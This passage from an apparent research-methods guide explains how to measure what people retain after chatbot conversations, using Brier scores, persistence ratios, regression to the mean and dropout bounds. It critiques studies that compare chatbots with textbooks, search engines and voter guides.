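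Each claim needs a written reference answer that records the evidence, the date and any disagreement among the people who judged it. The researcher should prepare these answers before the study, using sources other than the chatbot.

Controlling which claims the chatbot discusses is harder, because users steer the conversation. Some may never be told that antibiotics do not kill viruses. Analysing only the users who were told could bias the results, because they may have asked better questions or known more to begin with, and the comparison group was not selected in the same way. It is better to give everyone the same opening question, read the transcripts to see how often each claim came up, and keep everyone in the main analysis. The test should also include some related claims that did not come up.

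People who take more than one test need a different version each time, or they may repeat their earlier answers. Each version should have the same mix of true and false claims, and of claims discussed in the chat and related claims. Even then, if people score 80% on version A after the chat and 70% on version B a month later, they may have forgotten something, or B may be harder. Trattner solves this by having a random half of the participants take A first and the other half take B first, so that both versions contribute equally to the results on each date. Groups that take only one test can all answer the same questions.

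### Disputed claims and facts that change

Graham left out a question about the origin of the COVID-19 virus because scientists had been too quick to rule out a laboratory leak and there was no clear right answer. He also dropped questions about US unemployment, inflation, economic growth and the budget deficit from a follow-up survey in August 2020, because the pandemic had changed the correct answers since the first survey in March.

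Facts can change during a chatbot study too. If official advice about a medicine changes, a participant who has followed the news will look wrong by the old answer key. Putting a date in the claim solves this, as in "US unemployment was below 5% in January 2020", but people rarely need to know an old figure. For current facts, the researcher should recheck every reference answer on the day of the test and drop, for all groups, any claim whose answer has changed. The researcher has to set this rule in advance, because otherwise it would be easy to drop the claims that make the chatbot look bad.

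When experts disagree about a claim, the question can test whether people know about the disagreement, with options such as "most evidence supports this", "most evidence is against this" and "the evidence is mixed". The researcher should not count either side as right, because a chatbot that leaves people certain about an open question has misled them, whichever side they take.

### Scoring confidence

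People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. When they say they are 80% sure, for example, they should be right about 80% of the time. The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability a person gives that their answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The table shows three people's scores for the claim that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter.

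| Person | Answer | Stated chance of being right | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | False (right) | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² | 0.01 |
| Tom | True (wrong) | 50% | (0.5 − 0)² | 0.25 |
| Leila | True (wrong) | 90% | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |

Ordinary scoring would give Tom and Leila the same score, although Tom was only guessing and Leila would eat the rice. Tom would also have scored 0.25 if he had guessed "false", so his score doesn't depend on luck.

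Squaring the difference between someone's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) gives them a reason to report their confidence honestly. Suppose someone thinks their answer is 70% likely to be right. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% would give an expected score of 0.30 and saying 50% would give 0.25, which are both worse because lower scores are better. Without the square, the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

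Researchers average the score over many claims. Someone who always says 90% and is right nine times out of ten averages 0.09. If they're right only six times out of ten, they average 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. But the average also depends on how much people know. Someone who always says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but still averages 0.25. Trattner therefore advises also reporting accuracy and calibration separately.

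None of this works with a slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain". If a researcher reads its position as a number from 0 to 1, someone who chooses "guessing" gets a p of 0, although a guess at a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right. A lucky guess would score 1, the worst possible result, and an unlucky guess would score a perfect 0. Relabelling the slider afterwards to run from 50% to 100% corrects the "guessing" end, but someone who chose the middle may not have meant 75%. Trattner warns that such rescaled ratings cannot support a claim that people are overconfident.

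Percentages need explaining too. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's percentage confidence to mean the chance that its answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. People may be just as unclear about what a percentage means when they rate their own confidence.

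A short exercise can help people report how sure they are. Graham randomly assigned half of his participants to read about four imaginary people answering a question about the national price of petrol. One has no car and doesn't know the price, so should say 50%. Another knows local prices but not those in the rest of the country, and should say 70%. The exercise took most people little more than a minute. It raised the correlation between people's beliefs in false answers at the first and second surveys from 0.15 to 0.21, an improvement of nearly 40%, though the correlation is still weak.

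### Changing sides and changing strength

A conversation can change how strongly people believe something without changing which side they are on. In their slider experiment, Wu and colleagues measured the two separately. The slider ran from 0 to 100, and they subtracted 50 from people's ratings before and after the AI response, so that the sign showed which side the person was on. They then calculated:

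belief switch = 1 if x_before and x_after have opposite signs, and 0 if not

belief shift = a × (x_after − x_before)

Here x is the rating minus 50, and a is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose the AI says that a statement is false. One reader's rating moves from 95 to 55, a shift of −1 × (5 − 45) = 40 points but not a switch. Another's moves from 55 to 45, a shift of only 10 points, but it counts as a switch. An accuracy score would record an improvement only for the second reader, although the first reader's rating moved four times as far.

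When participants checked facts, the AI always gave the right answer, and their share of correct answers rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Across both facts and opinions, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases. In 28.7% they already agreed with the AI and became more certain, and in 9.0% they still disagreed but less strongly. Recording only which side people were on would have missed the last two kinds of change, which made up more than a third of cases.

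These were immediate beliefs, but a researcher could use the same formulas for retained belief by replacing the second rating with one from a month later and comparing the average shift with a comparison group's. Wu and colleagues blocked the slider's midpoint so that participants had to take a side. After a month, many people will have forgotten the answer, so they should be able to choose 50 in the follow-up.

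### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is for a study in which people asked a chatbot whether to take leftover antibiotics for a cold. Both groups answer it a month later. It begins: "Please answer from memory. Tell us what you think is true now, even if you have read something different. There is no answer that we would prefer."

1. "What kinds of illness do antibiotics work against, and what kinds do they not work against?" (open answer)
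2. "You have a cold and find some unused antibiotics at home. What would you do, and why?" (open answer)
3. "Is this statement true or false?", followed by "What is the chance that your answer is right, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100% (certain)?" (for each statement in the table)
4. "Where did you learn this?" (for each statement about antibiotics or colds)
5. "Did you look anything up while answering? Your payment does not depend on this."

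| Statement | Reference answer | Relation to the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics kill viruses. | False | Discussed |
| Antibiotics can cure some bacterial infections. | True | Discussed |
| Antibiotics help people get over a cold faster. | False | Discussed |
| Viruses cause colds. | True | Discussed |
| Antibiotics can cure flu, which is a viral infection. | False | Related |
| Antibiotics can treat strep throat, which is a bacterial infection. | True | Related |
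| Lasers work by focusing sound waves. | False | Unrelated |
| Electrons are smaller than atoms. | True | Unrelated |

The open questions come first because the statements would suggest answers to them. Participants see one statement at a time, in random order, and cannot go back. The 50% option replaces "don't know". The unrelated statements, which cover facts Graham also asked about, serve as a check. If chatbot users do better on these too, something other than the conversation is probably affecting the scores, such as more people looking things up. Everyone sees the right answers at the end.

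A reviewer should look for these faults, some of which this questionnaire has:

- Several statements test the same fact. Anyone who knows that antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses can answer four of these eight, so they provide less evidence than four separate facts would.
- A statement makes two claims. Someone could reject the statement about strep throat because they think a virus causes it. Leaving out the cause would create a different problem, because people would then need to know something that the chat may not have covered.
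- The wording copies the chatbot's. People may then recognise the sentence without having understood it.
- The wording gives the answer away, for example because only the false statements contain "always". People who know nothing about the subject should get about half the answers right in a pilot.
- The questions are too easy. If 95% of the comparison group know an answer, the chatbot can add at most five percentage points.
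- The researcher chose the statements after reading the transcripts, and may have picked the ones that the chatbot explained best.

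## Calculating how much of an effect lasted

Comparing what users believed just after the conversation with what they believe at follow-up can badly overstate how much of the effect lasted. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) includes enough detail to show why.

They recruited 375 adults online and showed them 16 false statements about psychology, such as "We only use 10% of our brain's full potential". Participants rated each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only people who rated at least one above 50 could take part. The survey then showed each person the statement they had rated highest and asked why they believed it. A computer randomly assigned them to three groups of 125:

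- **AI dialogue:** three rounds of conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which received the person's rating and reasons and argued against the statement
- **Textbook passage:** about 625 words on the same topic
- **Unrelated chat:** three rounds with the same model about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets

Corbett and Tangen call the passages a textbook refutation, but they told the AI that wrote them to address the myth only indirectly, without mentioning or refuting it. A textbook passage that named the myth might have worked better.

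Participants repeated the survey immediately afterwards, ten days later and two months later. The table shows the average rating of the statement each person had rated highest at the start, for the 311 people who answered all four surveys.

| Group | Before | Immediately after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | 91.19 | 52.33 | 50.29 | 57.12 |
| Textbook passage | 92.73 | 62.20 | 63.74 | 66.47 |
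| Unrelated chat | 89.12 | 85.38 | 77.66 | 75.39 |

### Why the AI group alone is misleading

In the AI group, belief fell by 38.9 points immediately and was still 34.1 points below its starting level after two months. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that 88% of the effect lasted. At ten days, belief was 40.9 points below its starting level, so the effect seems to have grown by then.

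But belief also fell among people who had chatted about firefighters and pets. It was down 3.7 points immediately and 13.7 points after two months, although nobody had given them a reason to doubt the statement. The AI group's belief would presumably have fallen in the same way without the corrective dialogue, so the dialogue did not cause that part of the fall.

The persistence ratio removes it. It is the difference between the treatment and comparison groups at follow-up, divided by the same difference immediately after the conversation. Using each group's fall from its starting level:

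AI dialogue: (34.07 − 13.73) / (38.86 − 3.74) = 20.34 / 35.12 = 0.58

Textbook passage: (26.26 − 13.73) / (30.53 − 3.74) = 12.53 / 26.79 = 0.47

About 58% of the AI dialogue's effect remained after two months, compared with about 47% of the textbook passage's. Without the comparison group, the textbook figure would have been 86%.

| | Immediately | 10 days | 2 months | Share left at 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
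| AI dialogue, fall in belief | 38.9 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 88% |
| Textbook passage, fall in belief | 30.5 | 29.0 | 26.3 | 86% |
| AI dialogue, net of unrelated chat | 35.1 | 29.4 | 20.3 | 58% |
| Textbook passage, net of unrelated chat | 26.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 47% |

Swire-Thompson and colleagues' formula for returning belief has the same weakness if researchers apply it to a single group. For the AI group, it would put the share of lost belief that had come back at only 12%, which is just 100% minus the 88%.

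The ratio depends slightly on how researchers account for starting beliefs. The AI group began two points higher than the unrelated-chat group. Subtracting the starting levels gives 58%, while comparing the groups' ratings directly gives 55%. Corbett and Tangen's own estimates, which adjust statistically for each person's starting belief, also give 55% for the AI dialogue, and 44% for the textbook passage.

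Chance affects the ratio much more. Corbett and Tangen do not report a margin of error for the ratio, but their standard errors allow a rough estimate. If the immediate and two-month estimates were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 79% for the AI dialogue and from about 12% to 76% for the textbook passage. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because mostly the same people were measured both times. Even so, the study cannot show that a larger share of the effect lasted for the AI dialogue than for the passage.

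Any report of a ratio should also include the effects used to calculate it. If a conversation shifts belief by one point immediately and two points later, the ratio is 200%, but both shifts may be noise. A ratio of 58% also does not mean that 58% of people stayed persuaded. After two months, the AI group still rated the myth at 57 on average, slightly on the "true" side of the scale.

### Why belief fell after a chat about pets

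The most likely explanation is regression to the mean. When researchers pick people or answers because a measurement was unusually high, the next measurement tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. Cambridge University Press' *The mean side of the force* (2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only patients whose diastolic blood pressure is at least 95. Some of them will have had a high reading that day by chance, so the group's average will fall without any treatment. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, people can easily mistake this fall for the effect of a programme if there is no equivalent comparison group.

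A belief rating also varies by chance. Someone who usually rates a statement around 80 might give it 92 one day and 74 on another, depending on their mood or what they have just been thinking about. Corbett and Tangen followed the highest of each person's 16 ratings, which will often have happened to be high that day. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that this problem gets worse when there is more measurement error and when selection is based on a starting value. Corbett and Tangen selected on a starting value and measured it with a single question, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation* points out that single questions are often unreliable.

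A standard formula shows how large the drop might be:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings of the same statement by the same people. In pilot testing it averaged 0.733 over ten days. The statement that liars are easy to detect through their body language had an average rating of 62.6, so someone who rated it 90 would be expected to rate it 62.6 + 0.733 × (90 − 62.6) = 82.7 the next time, a fall of about seven points. For the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, which had an average rating of 46.3, the expected fall from a rating of 90 is about 12 points. These figures are rough, since r will differ between statements, but they are similar in size to the 11.5 points that the unrelated-chat group lost by the tenth day.

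The timing is also consistent with this explanation. A few minutes after the first survey, people could remember their answers and repeat them. Ten days later they had to judge the statement afresh, and most of the drop in belief had happened by then. Belief fell by only another 2.3 points over the next seven weeks.

Repeated testing could also have contributed. By the end, participants had seen the same 16 statements four times, and all of them were false. Some people may have become suspicious of the whole list, but the effect was probably small, because the unrelated-chat group's average belief in the other 15 statements fell by only about one point over the two months. An effect on the top-rated statement alone is harder to rule out. The survey had singled it out and asked people to defend it, which might have led some to doubt it or look it up at home.

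Subtracting the comparison group's fall removes both influences if they affect the groups equally at each test. They may not have done so quite equally immediately after the conversation. People in the unrelated-chat group could repeat their earlier rating, but people in the AI group had just been given reasons to reconsider theirs, so ratings that were high by chance may have dropped straight away. In that case, the immediate effect of 35.1 points includes some regression that the comparison group had not yet shown, and 58% is too low.

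Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about each belief twice before the conversation, a few days apart. They can use the first answer to choose the statement and the second as its starting level. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests repeated measurements before treatment in pain trials, because patients may join during a flare-up. Using several questions for each belief would reduce the chance variation itself. Testing some people only at two months would show how much the repeated surveys affected answers.

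### Did the AI and the textbook converge?

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the effects of the AI dialogue and the textbook passage converged by two months, because the difference between them was statistically significant at the first two tests but not at the last. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the AI group's belief was lower than the textbook group's by 9.8 points immediately afterward, 12.2 points at ten days and 8.1 points at two months.

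Among the people who answered every survey, the unadjusted gap in lost belief between the AI and textbook groups shrank only slightly, from 8.3 points at the first test to 7.8 at two months. Belief rose by similar amounts in both groups after the first test, by 4.8 points in the AI group and 4.3 in the textbook group.

The last difference (AI minus textbook) was less certain. Its 95% interval ran from −17.3 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a large advantage for the AI dialogue to a very small advantage for the passage. The interval is wider partly because Corbett and Tangen adjusted it for comparing three pairs of groups, which they did not do for the immediate difference. Calculated the same way as the immediate interval, it would run from about −15.8 to −0.4 and would just exclude zero.

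To show convergence, researchers would have to test whether the gap between the two groups shrank. Corbett and Tangen found that the three groups changed differently over time, but this may be due to the unrelated-chat group, whose belief fell ten points after the first test while belief in the other two groups rose.

Showing that two groups ended up about equal takes a different test again. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, observes that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. A small or noisy study will produce non-significant results even when the difference is large. And no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. It works like this:

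1. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about, for example five points.
2. They test whether the AI group's advantage is smaller than five points.
3. They test whether the textbook group's advantage is smaller than five points.
4. If both tests are significant, they can treat the groups as equivalent for practical purposes.

An easy way to run both tests at the 5% level is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In Corbett and Tangen's study, that interval runs from about −14.6 to −1.6, so the study doesn't establish that the groups are equivalent. It would do so only if a difference of nearly 15 points were too small to matter. Even if the true difference were zero, a study would need roughly five times as many people to have a good chance of establishing equivalence within five points.

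The limit is hard to choose. For pain on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives nine millimetres, because patients with back pain begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. There is no obvious equivalent for belief in a myth. One option is to find out how far a rating has to move before people would act differently, such as by no longer paying for a course that claims to unlock the other 90% of their brain.

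With enough participants, a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent by this test. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of repeated statements, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about".

### People who did not come back

By two months, 11.2% of the AI group, 20.0% of the unrelated-chat group and 8.0% of the textbook group had dropped out. If the people the AI failed to convince were less willing to return, its effect would look more durable than it was.

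Corbett and Tangen found no significant difference in starting beliefs between the people who left and those who stayed, but this check doesn't cover how people had responded to the conversation. The published average rating immediately after the dialogue was 50.7 for the whole AI group and 52.3 for those who went on to answer every survey, so the people missing from the later analysis must have averaged roughly 40. They had been more persuaded than the others, so leaving them out may make the AI dialogue's effect at two months look too small.

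Bounds show how far missing people could change the result. The simplest method fills in the most extreme answers possible. In the worst case for the AI dialogue, everyone missing from the AI group would have rated the myth at 100 and everyone missing from the unrelated-chat group at 0. If the averages in the first table hold for everyone who returned, the calculation for two months is:

AI dialogue: 0.888 × 57.12 + 0.112 × 100 = 61.9

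Unrelated chat: 0.800 × 75.39 + 0.200 × 0 = 60.3

The AI group would then believe the myth 1.6 points more than the comparison group. Swapping the extreme answers gives the best case, in which the AI group believes it 29.6 points less. The observed difference is 18.3 points. The distance between the two bounds is always the length of the scale multiplied by the sum of the dropout rates, here 100 × (0.112 + 0.200) = 31.2 points. That is wide enough here for the range to include zero effect. Fewer textbook readers dropped out, so the bounds on the AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook passage are closer together, from −0.8 to 18.4 points.

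The worst case is hardly believable because it requires every missing person in one group to have become certain of the myth and every missing person in the other to have completely rejected it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) use a less extreme method, Lee bounds, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They remove people from the group with the higher return rate until the rates match, taking out those with the lowest scores in one calculation and those with the highest in another.

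In Corbett and Tangen's study, 111 people returned in the AI group and 100 in the unrelated-chat group, so the method would remove 11 AI users. The paper's tables don't include individual ratings, but the effect would be between 12.0 and 23.0 points even if those 11 had all answered 0 or all answered 100.

| Assumption about missing people | AI dialogue's effect at 2 months, in points |
|---|---|
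| They resemble those who returned | 18.3 |
| Most extreme answers possible | −1.6 to 29.6 |
| Lee bounds, with the most extreme ratings removed | 12.0 to 23.0 |

Lee bounds are narrower because they also assume that anyone who would return after an unrelated chat would return after an AI dialogue. They apply only to people who would return whichever group they were in. Like the other figures in the table, they leave out sampling error, which adds several points on each side.

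Costello and colleagues also weighted the people who returned. If only half of the participants with a given combination of age, politics and earlier answers come back, each one who returns counts twice. In one of their follow-ups, weighting reduced an effect from 3.3 points to 2.3, which was no longer significant. Weighting cannot account for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

A common shortcut is to assume that every missing participant returned to their starting belief. This is less cautious than it sounds when applied to both of Corbett and Tangen's groups. It lowers the persistence ratio only from 58% to 55%, because it also removes the downward drift of the missing participants in the comparison group. Applying it only to the AI group lowers the ratio to 47%.

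### The persistence coefficient

A follow-up study often has too few participants to detect what remains of an effect. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore use another measure, the persistence coefficient. It shows whether the people who changed their minds most during the first session are still furthest from where they started. They estimate it with this equation:

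t2 − t0 = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

Here t0 is a person's rating before the conversation, t1 the rating immediately afterwards and t2 the rating at follow-up. The persistence coefficient, b1, would be 1 if everyone kept all of their immediate change and 0 if the immediate change were unrelated to the later one. The last term adjusts for starting beliefs, because a starting rating that was too high by chance would make both changes look like falls.

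The coefficient is easier to detect than a difference between groups because it uses differences between individuals within each group. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, persistence, variation and sample size. The coefficient was usually significant in 85% of the combinations, and the difference between the assigned groups at follow-up was usually significant in 41%. In their study of US voters, the coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34 after more than a month, or 0.25 if the 16% of participants who did not return had gone back to their starting views. Comparing the groups as randomised suggested that 26% of the effect remained, but this estimate was not significantly different from zero.

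The coefficient is not a causal effect, because the equation doesn't include which group people were in. It counts a change of mind in the same way whether the AI caused it or not. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the participants have a conversation that lowers their belief by ten points immediately and has no effect at all by the follow-up. Suppose also that ratings in both groups shift during the first session for other reasons, with an SD of ten points, and that these shifts last and are unrelated to people's starting beliefs or group. The persistence ratio is 0 / 10 = 0. The coefficient is the variance of the lasting shifts divided by the variance of all immediate change:

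b1 = 10² / (10² + 25) = 0.8

The 25 is the variance that comes from half the people dropping by ten points and the other half not. The coefficient suggests that 80% of the change lasted, although none of the conversation's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They think beliefs are unlikely to have shifted for reasons other than the treatment between the first two ratings, which were only about eight minutes apart. The short gap makes large shifts less likely, but in a study like Corbett and Tangen's, having to justify a belief after rating it could make some people doubt it before they read anything from the AI. The simulations cannot show whether such shifts occur, because they assume that the treatment causes all of the immediate change. Unlike these shifts, chance variation in the second rating pulls the coefficient towards zero.

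The two kinds of analysis can give different results, as they did in Costello and colleagues' study. About a month after people had a conversation about one conspiracy theory, the researchers asked them about a different event. The persistence coefficient was 0.12 and statistically significant, but being assigned to the debunking conversation had made no detectable difference. The coefficient was 0.10 among people who had that conversation and 0.26 among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think it unlikely that some other influence shaped both the immediate and the later answers, but they treat the coefficient as only suggestive because it does not identify a causal effect.

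## What people retain from chatbots compared with search and textbooks

Corbett and Tangen's chatbot argued against a single myth that each person already believed. More often, people ask a chatbot about something they know little about, and could have used a search engine or a textbook instead. Several experiments have compared these sources and tested people again days or weeks later, without the tools. In most, chatbot users did better at first but about the same as everyone else on the later test. In one, they did much worse than the others after six weeks.

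### Six weeks after a presentation

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to study with or without ChatGPT. Each student had two weeks to research one topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute presentation for eight to ten classmates. Half could use ChatGPT much as they normally would, and the other half could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI assistants. About 45 days later, students took a supervised surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 ChatGPT users who took it averaged 57.5% and the 42 other students averaged 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

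This is the strongest evidence that studying with a chatbot can leave people knowing less of the material weeks later. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten faster, or they may have learned less in the first place. Nobody tested the students when they finished studying, so the results can't distinguish between the two. The paper includes a graph of forgetting in which both groups start at 100% and the ChatGPT group drops more steeply, but Barcaui chose that starting point to draw the curves. The remedy depends on which happened, since reminders help people who forget but do little for people who never learned the material.

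The test also covered all the topics evenly, though each student had researched only one. If there were ten topics, for example, only two of the 20 questions would concern a student's own topic, and getting both right instead of both wrong would add ten percentage points. The 11-point gap between the group averages would then be too large to come from the students' own topics alone. Perhaps those who worked without ChatGPT read more widely, or listened more closely to their classmates.

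The students who studied without ChatGPT reported working longer, an average of 5.8 hours against 3.2. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale but remained significant. He concludes that ChatGPT harms memory in some way beyond shortening study. That conclusion is shaky because students estimated their own hours, and the averages are so far apart that the two groups probably included few students with similar study times to compare. The published figures for study time are also inconsistent. The averages and standard deviations imply a t-value (a measure of how clearly two groups differ) of about 11, but the paper gives 4.92.

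Nobody monitored whether the comparison group avoided AI. If some of them used it anyway, the real gap is probably larger.

### Two or three weeks after a lesson

Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, analyzed data from 123 information systems students who attended lectures on data privacy and then worked through three tasks in a supervised lab. Depending on their group, students could use ChatGPT, Google, a PDF of the course textbook or nothing. In the first task, they answered factual questions, such as what the EU's data protection law requires. In the second, they applied the law by advising a company about its website, and in the third they evaluated a privacy notice. Everyone took a quiz without tools after each task, and another with reworded questions three weeks after the final task.

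| Average score | No tool | E-textbook | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, immediately | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Facts, at follow-up | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Applying, immediately | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Applying, at follow-up | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Evaluating, immediately | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| Evaluating, at follow-up | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |

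On facts, ChatGPT users began 16.6 points ahead of the textbook group but finished 2.1 points behind it. Relative to the group that had no tool, the persistence ratio was (65.5 − 59.3) / (82.6 − 60.2) = 0.28 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Google.

Akgun and Toker emphasise this decline, but on the second task, which involved working out what a company should do with its cookies, ChatGPT users kept nearly all of their advantage over the no-tool group. They led by 20.2 points immediately and by 18.6 points at follow-up, a ratio of 0.92. Google's ratio was 0.91. On the third task, the tools made no detectable difference at either time. The no-tool group had the highest follow-up score, as Akgun and Toker point out, but it led by about four points at most and had been ahead from the start.

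These averages are imprecise because each group had only 25 to 38 people. For the facts at follow-up, a rough 95% interval for ChatGPT compared with the textbook runs from 14 points worse to 10 points better. The no-tool group was also a weak comparison, since its members had only their memory of the lecture. The analysis leaves out 29 of the 152 students who agreed to take part, mostly because they did not complete every task.

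In South Korea, 92 university students learned from a PDF textbook, Google and ChatGPT, using one on each of three days. Each session lasted 40 minutes and covered the solar system, statistical sampling or databases. Students answered nine multiple-choice questions at the end of each session and again, in a new order, two weeks later. At first, they scored lower after using the textbook than after using Google or ChatGPT. Two weeks later, scores for the textbook and Google no longer differed significantly. ChatGPT's lead over the textbook had shrunk but was still significant when averaged across the three subjects.

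Students learned less from the textbook to begin with and still knew no more two weeks later, but they had lost less of what they learned. The researchers concluded that books were better for long-term retention, which is true only in the sense that less was lost. For a student with an exam in two weeks, the score on the day matters more than how much it has fallen.

Two features of this experiment favoured ChatGPT. The researchers switched off keyword search in the PDF, and they used GPT-4o, the model the students learned from, to write the test, although professors reviewed the questions. Students in every condition also took notes, reviewed them, spent 20 minutes drawing a map of the concepts they had learned and then took the first test. Hardly anyone does this after asking a chatbot a question. These steps probably helped students remember the material, as self-testing did in Roediger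 and Karpicke's experiments, and may have hidden differences that the tools would otherwise have produced.

### Voters with a chatbot or a voter guide

A chatbot may do better than a textbook just because it supplies more relevant facts. Ash, Galletta and Opocher avoided this problem in *BallotBot* by giving chatbot users and readers the same facts. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half received the official voter guide as a web page. The others received BallotBot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that used the guide to answer questions.

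Voters first took a quiz with either BallotBot or the guide open. On in-depth questions, whose answers were further into the guide, BallotBot users scored about 89% and guide users about 76%, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to these questions. The groups did equally well on basic questions, whose answers were in the guide's opening pages. About a week later, 1,169 voters took another quiz without either source. The guide group scored 66.2%, and the BallotBot group scored 0.3 points lower, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

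The first quiz measured how well people could look things up, and the second measured what they remembered, so comparing them can't show that an effect did not persist, which is how Ash and colleagues describe the result. Trattner's protocol measures these separately. Without a closed-book quiz on the first day, nobody can tell whether BallotBot users ever knew more than the others, or calculate a persistence ratio. BallotBot users may not have learned much from the early quiz, because in about a third of their messages they pasted a survey question straight into the chat, and people can copy an answer without remembering it.

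The comparison a week later is still useful because it is much more precise than those in the student experiments. Its 95% interval runs from about 3.6 points worse for BallotBot to 3.0 points better. If differences of less than five points are too small to matter, the two sources left voters equally informed.

Both sources may have left voters no better informed than before, since the study had no comparison group without a source. Voters could also have learned about the measures from advertisements or friends during the election campaign. Participants could keep using their source between the quizzes, but only about 13% to 14% did. BallotBot users who went back to it scored 9.2 points higher than those who did not. However, they chose to go back, and they were older and more often Democrats, so the extra use may not explain their higher scores.

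### Judging new claims after the chatbot has gone

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a chatbot could teach people a lasting ability to recognise false news. Unlike facts about a ballot measure, which are useful for one vote, that skill would help people with claims the chatbot had never discussed.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2026) reports a study that recruited 105 people in the US and UK for three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot, judged them again, and judged new items on their own. The analysis includes the 67 people who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

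Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because people missed more of the fake ones. Rani and colleagues suggest that AI may ultimately weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot support that suggestion. Accuracy might have fallen just as much without the chatbot, because people got bored or the later items were harder. Or it might have risen with practice, in which case the chatbot reduced accuracy by more than the measured drop.

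Accuracy at the start of each session, two weeks after the previous conversation, is a better measure of what people retained than accuracy at the end. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the 95% interval ran from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so there may have been no decline. The steeper drop in accuracy at the end of sessions could reflect tiredness after discussing four items for up to nine rounds each. Rani and colleagues also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

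*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) compared people who talked to a chatbot with separate groups who read a written fact-check, received links to sources, or read unrelated news. About 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore judged genuine photographs with true or false captions. The chatbot asked a question at each of five steps, such as whether the image matched the caption, before it gave a verdict.

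Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better at telling true captions from false ones than the unrelated-news group, by 0.097 SD. The links and the written fact-check did not significantly improve this ability, although all three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, no group had an advantage in judging captions. Between the two tests, the chatbot group's accuracy fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the unrelated-news group, close to the 0.07 points it had gained.

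Jaidka and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot may have made people in India worse at judging claims it never discussed. The evidence for this harm is weak. The decline appeared in Singapore only on claims people had seen before and was not consistent in the US, yet a formal test showed no reliable difference between the countries. Researchers who divide their data in many ways will find some striking patterns by chance. It is safer to conclude that a small benefit disappeared within a week, which fits Churina and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where participants showed no lasting general skill.

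### Results from the first day only

Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants and found that people who learned about a subject from AI-written summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who worked through web links. Those who read the summaries also wrote advice on the subject that had less content and was less original. In the UK AI Security Institute's randomised trials, however, chatbots and internet search improved people's political knowledge equally.

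These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Melumad and Yun examined what people could write themselves, while the UK trials measured how far people believed true and false statements. Someone can recognise a true statement about immigration policy without being able to explain the policy.

Neither set of experiments shows what people would have remembered a month later. Shallow knowledge might fade faster, because people have fewer related facts to help them remember. Or the web users' lead might shrink, as ChatGPT's lead on facts did in Akgun and Toker's experiment. Groups that scored equally on the first day could also differ later, since people who found and compared several pages may have formed stronger memories than people who read a single answer.

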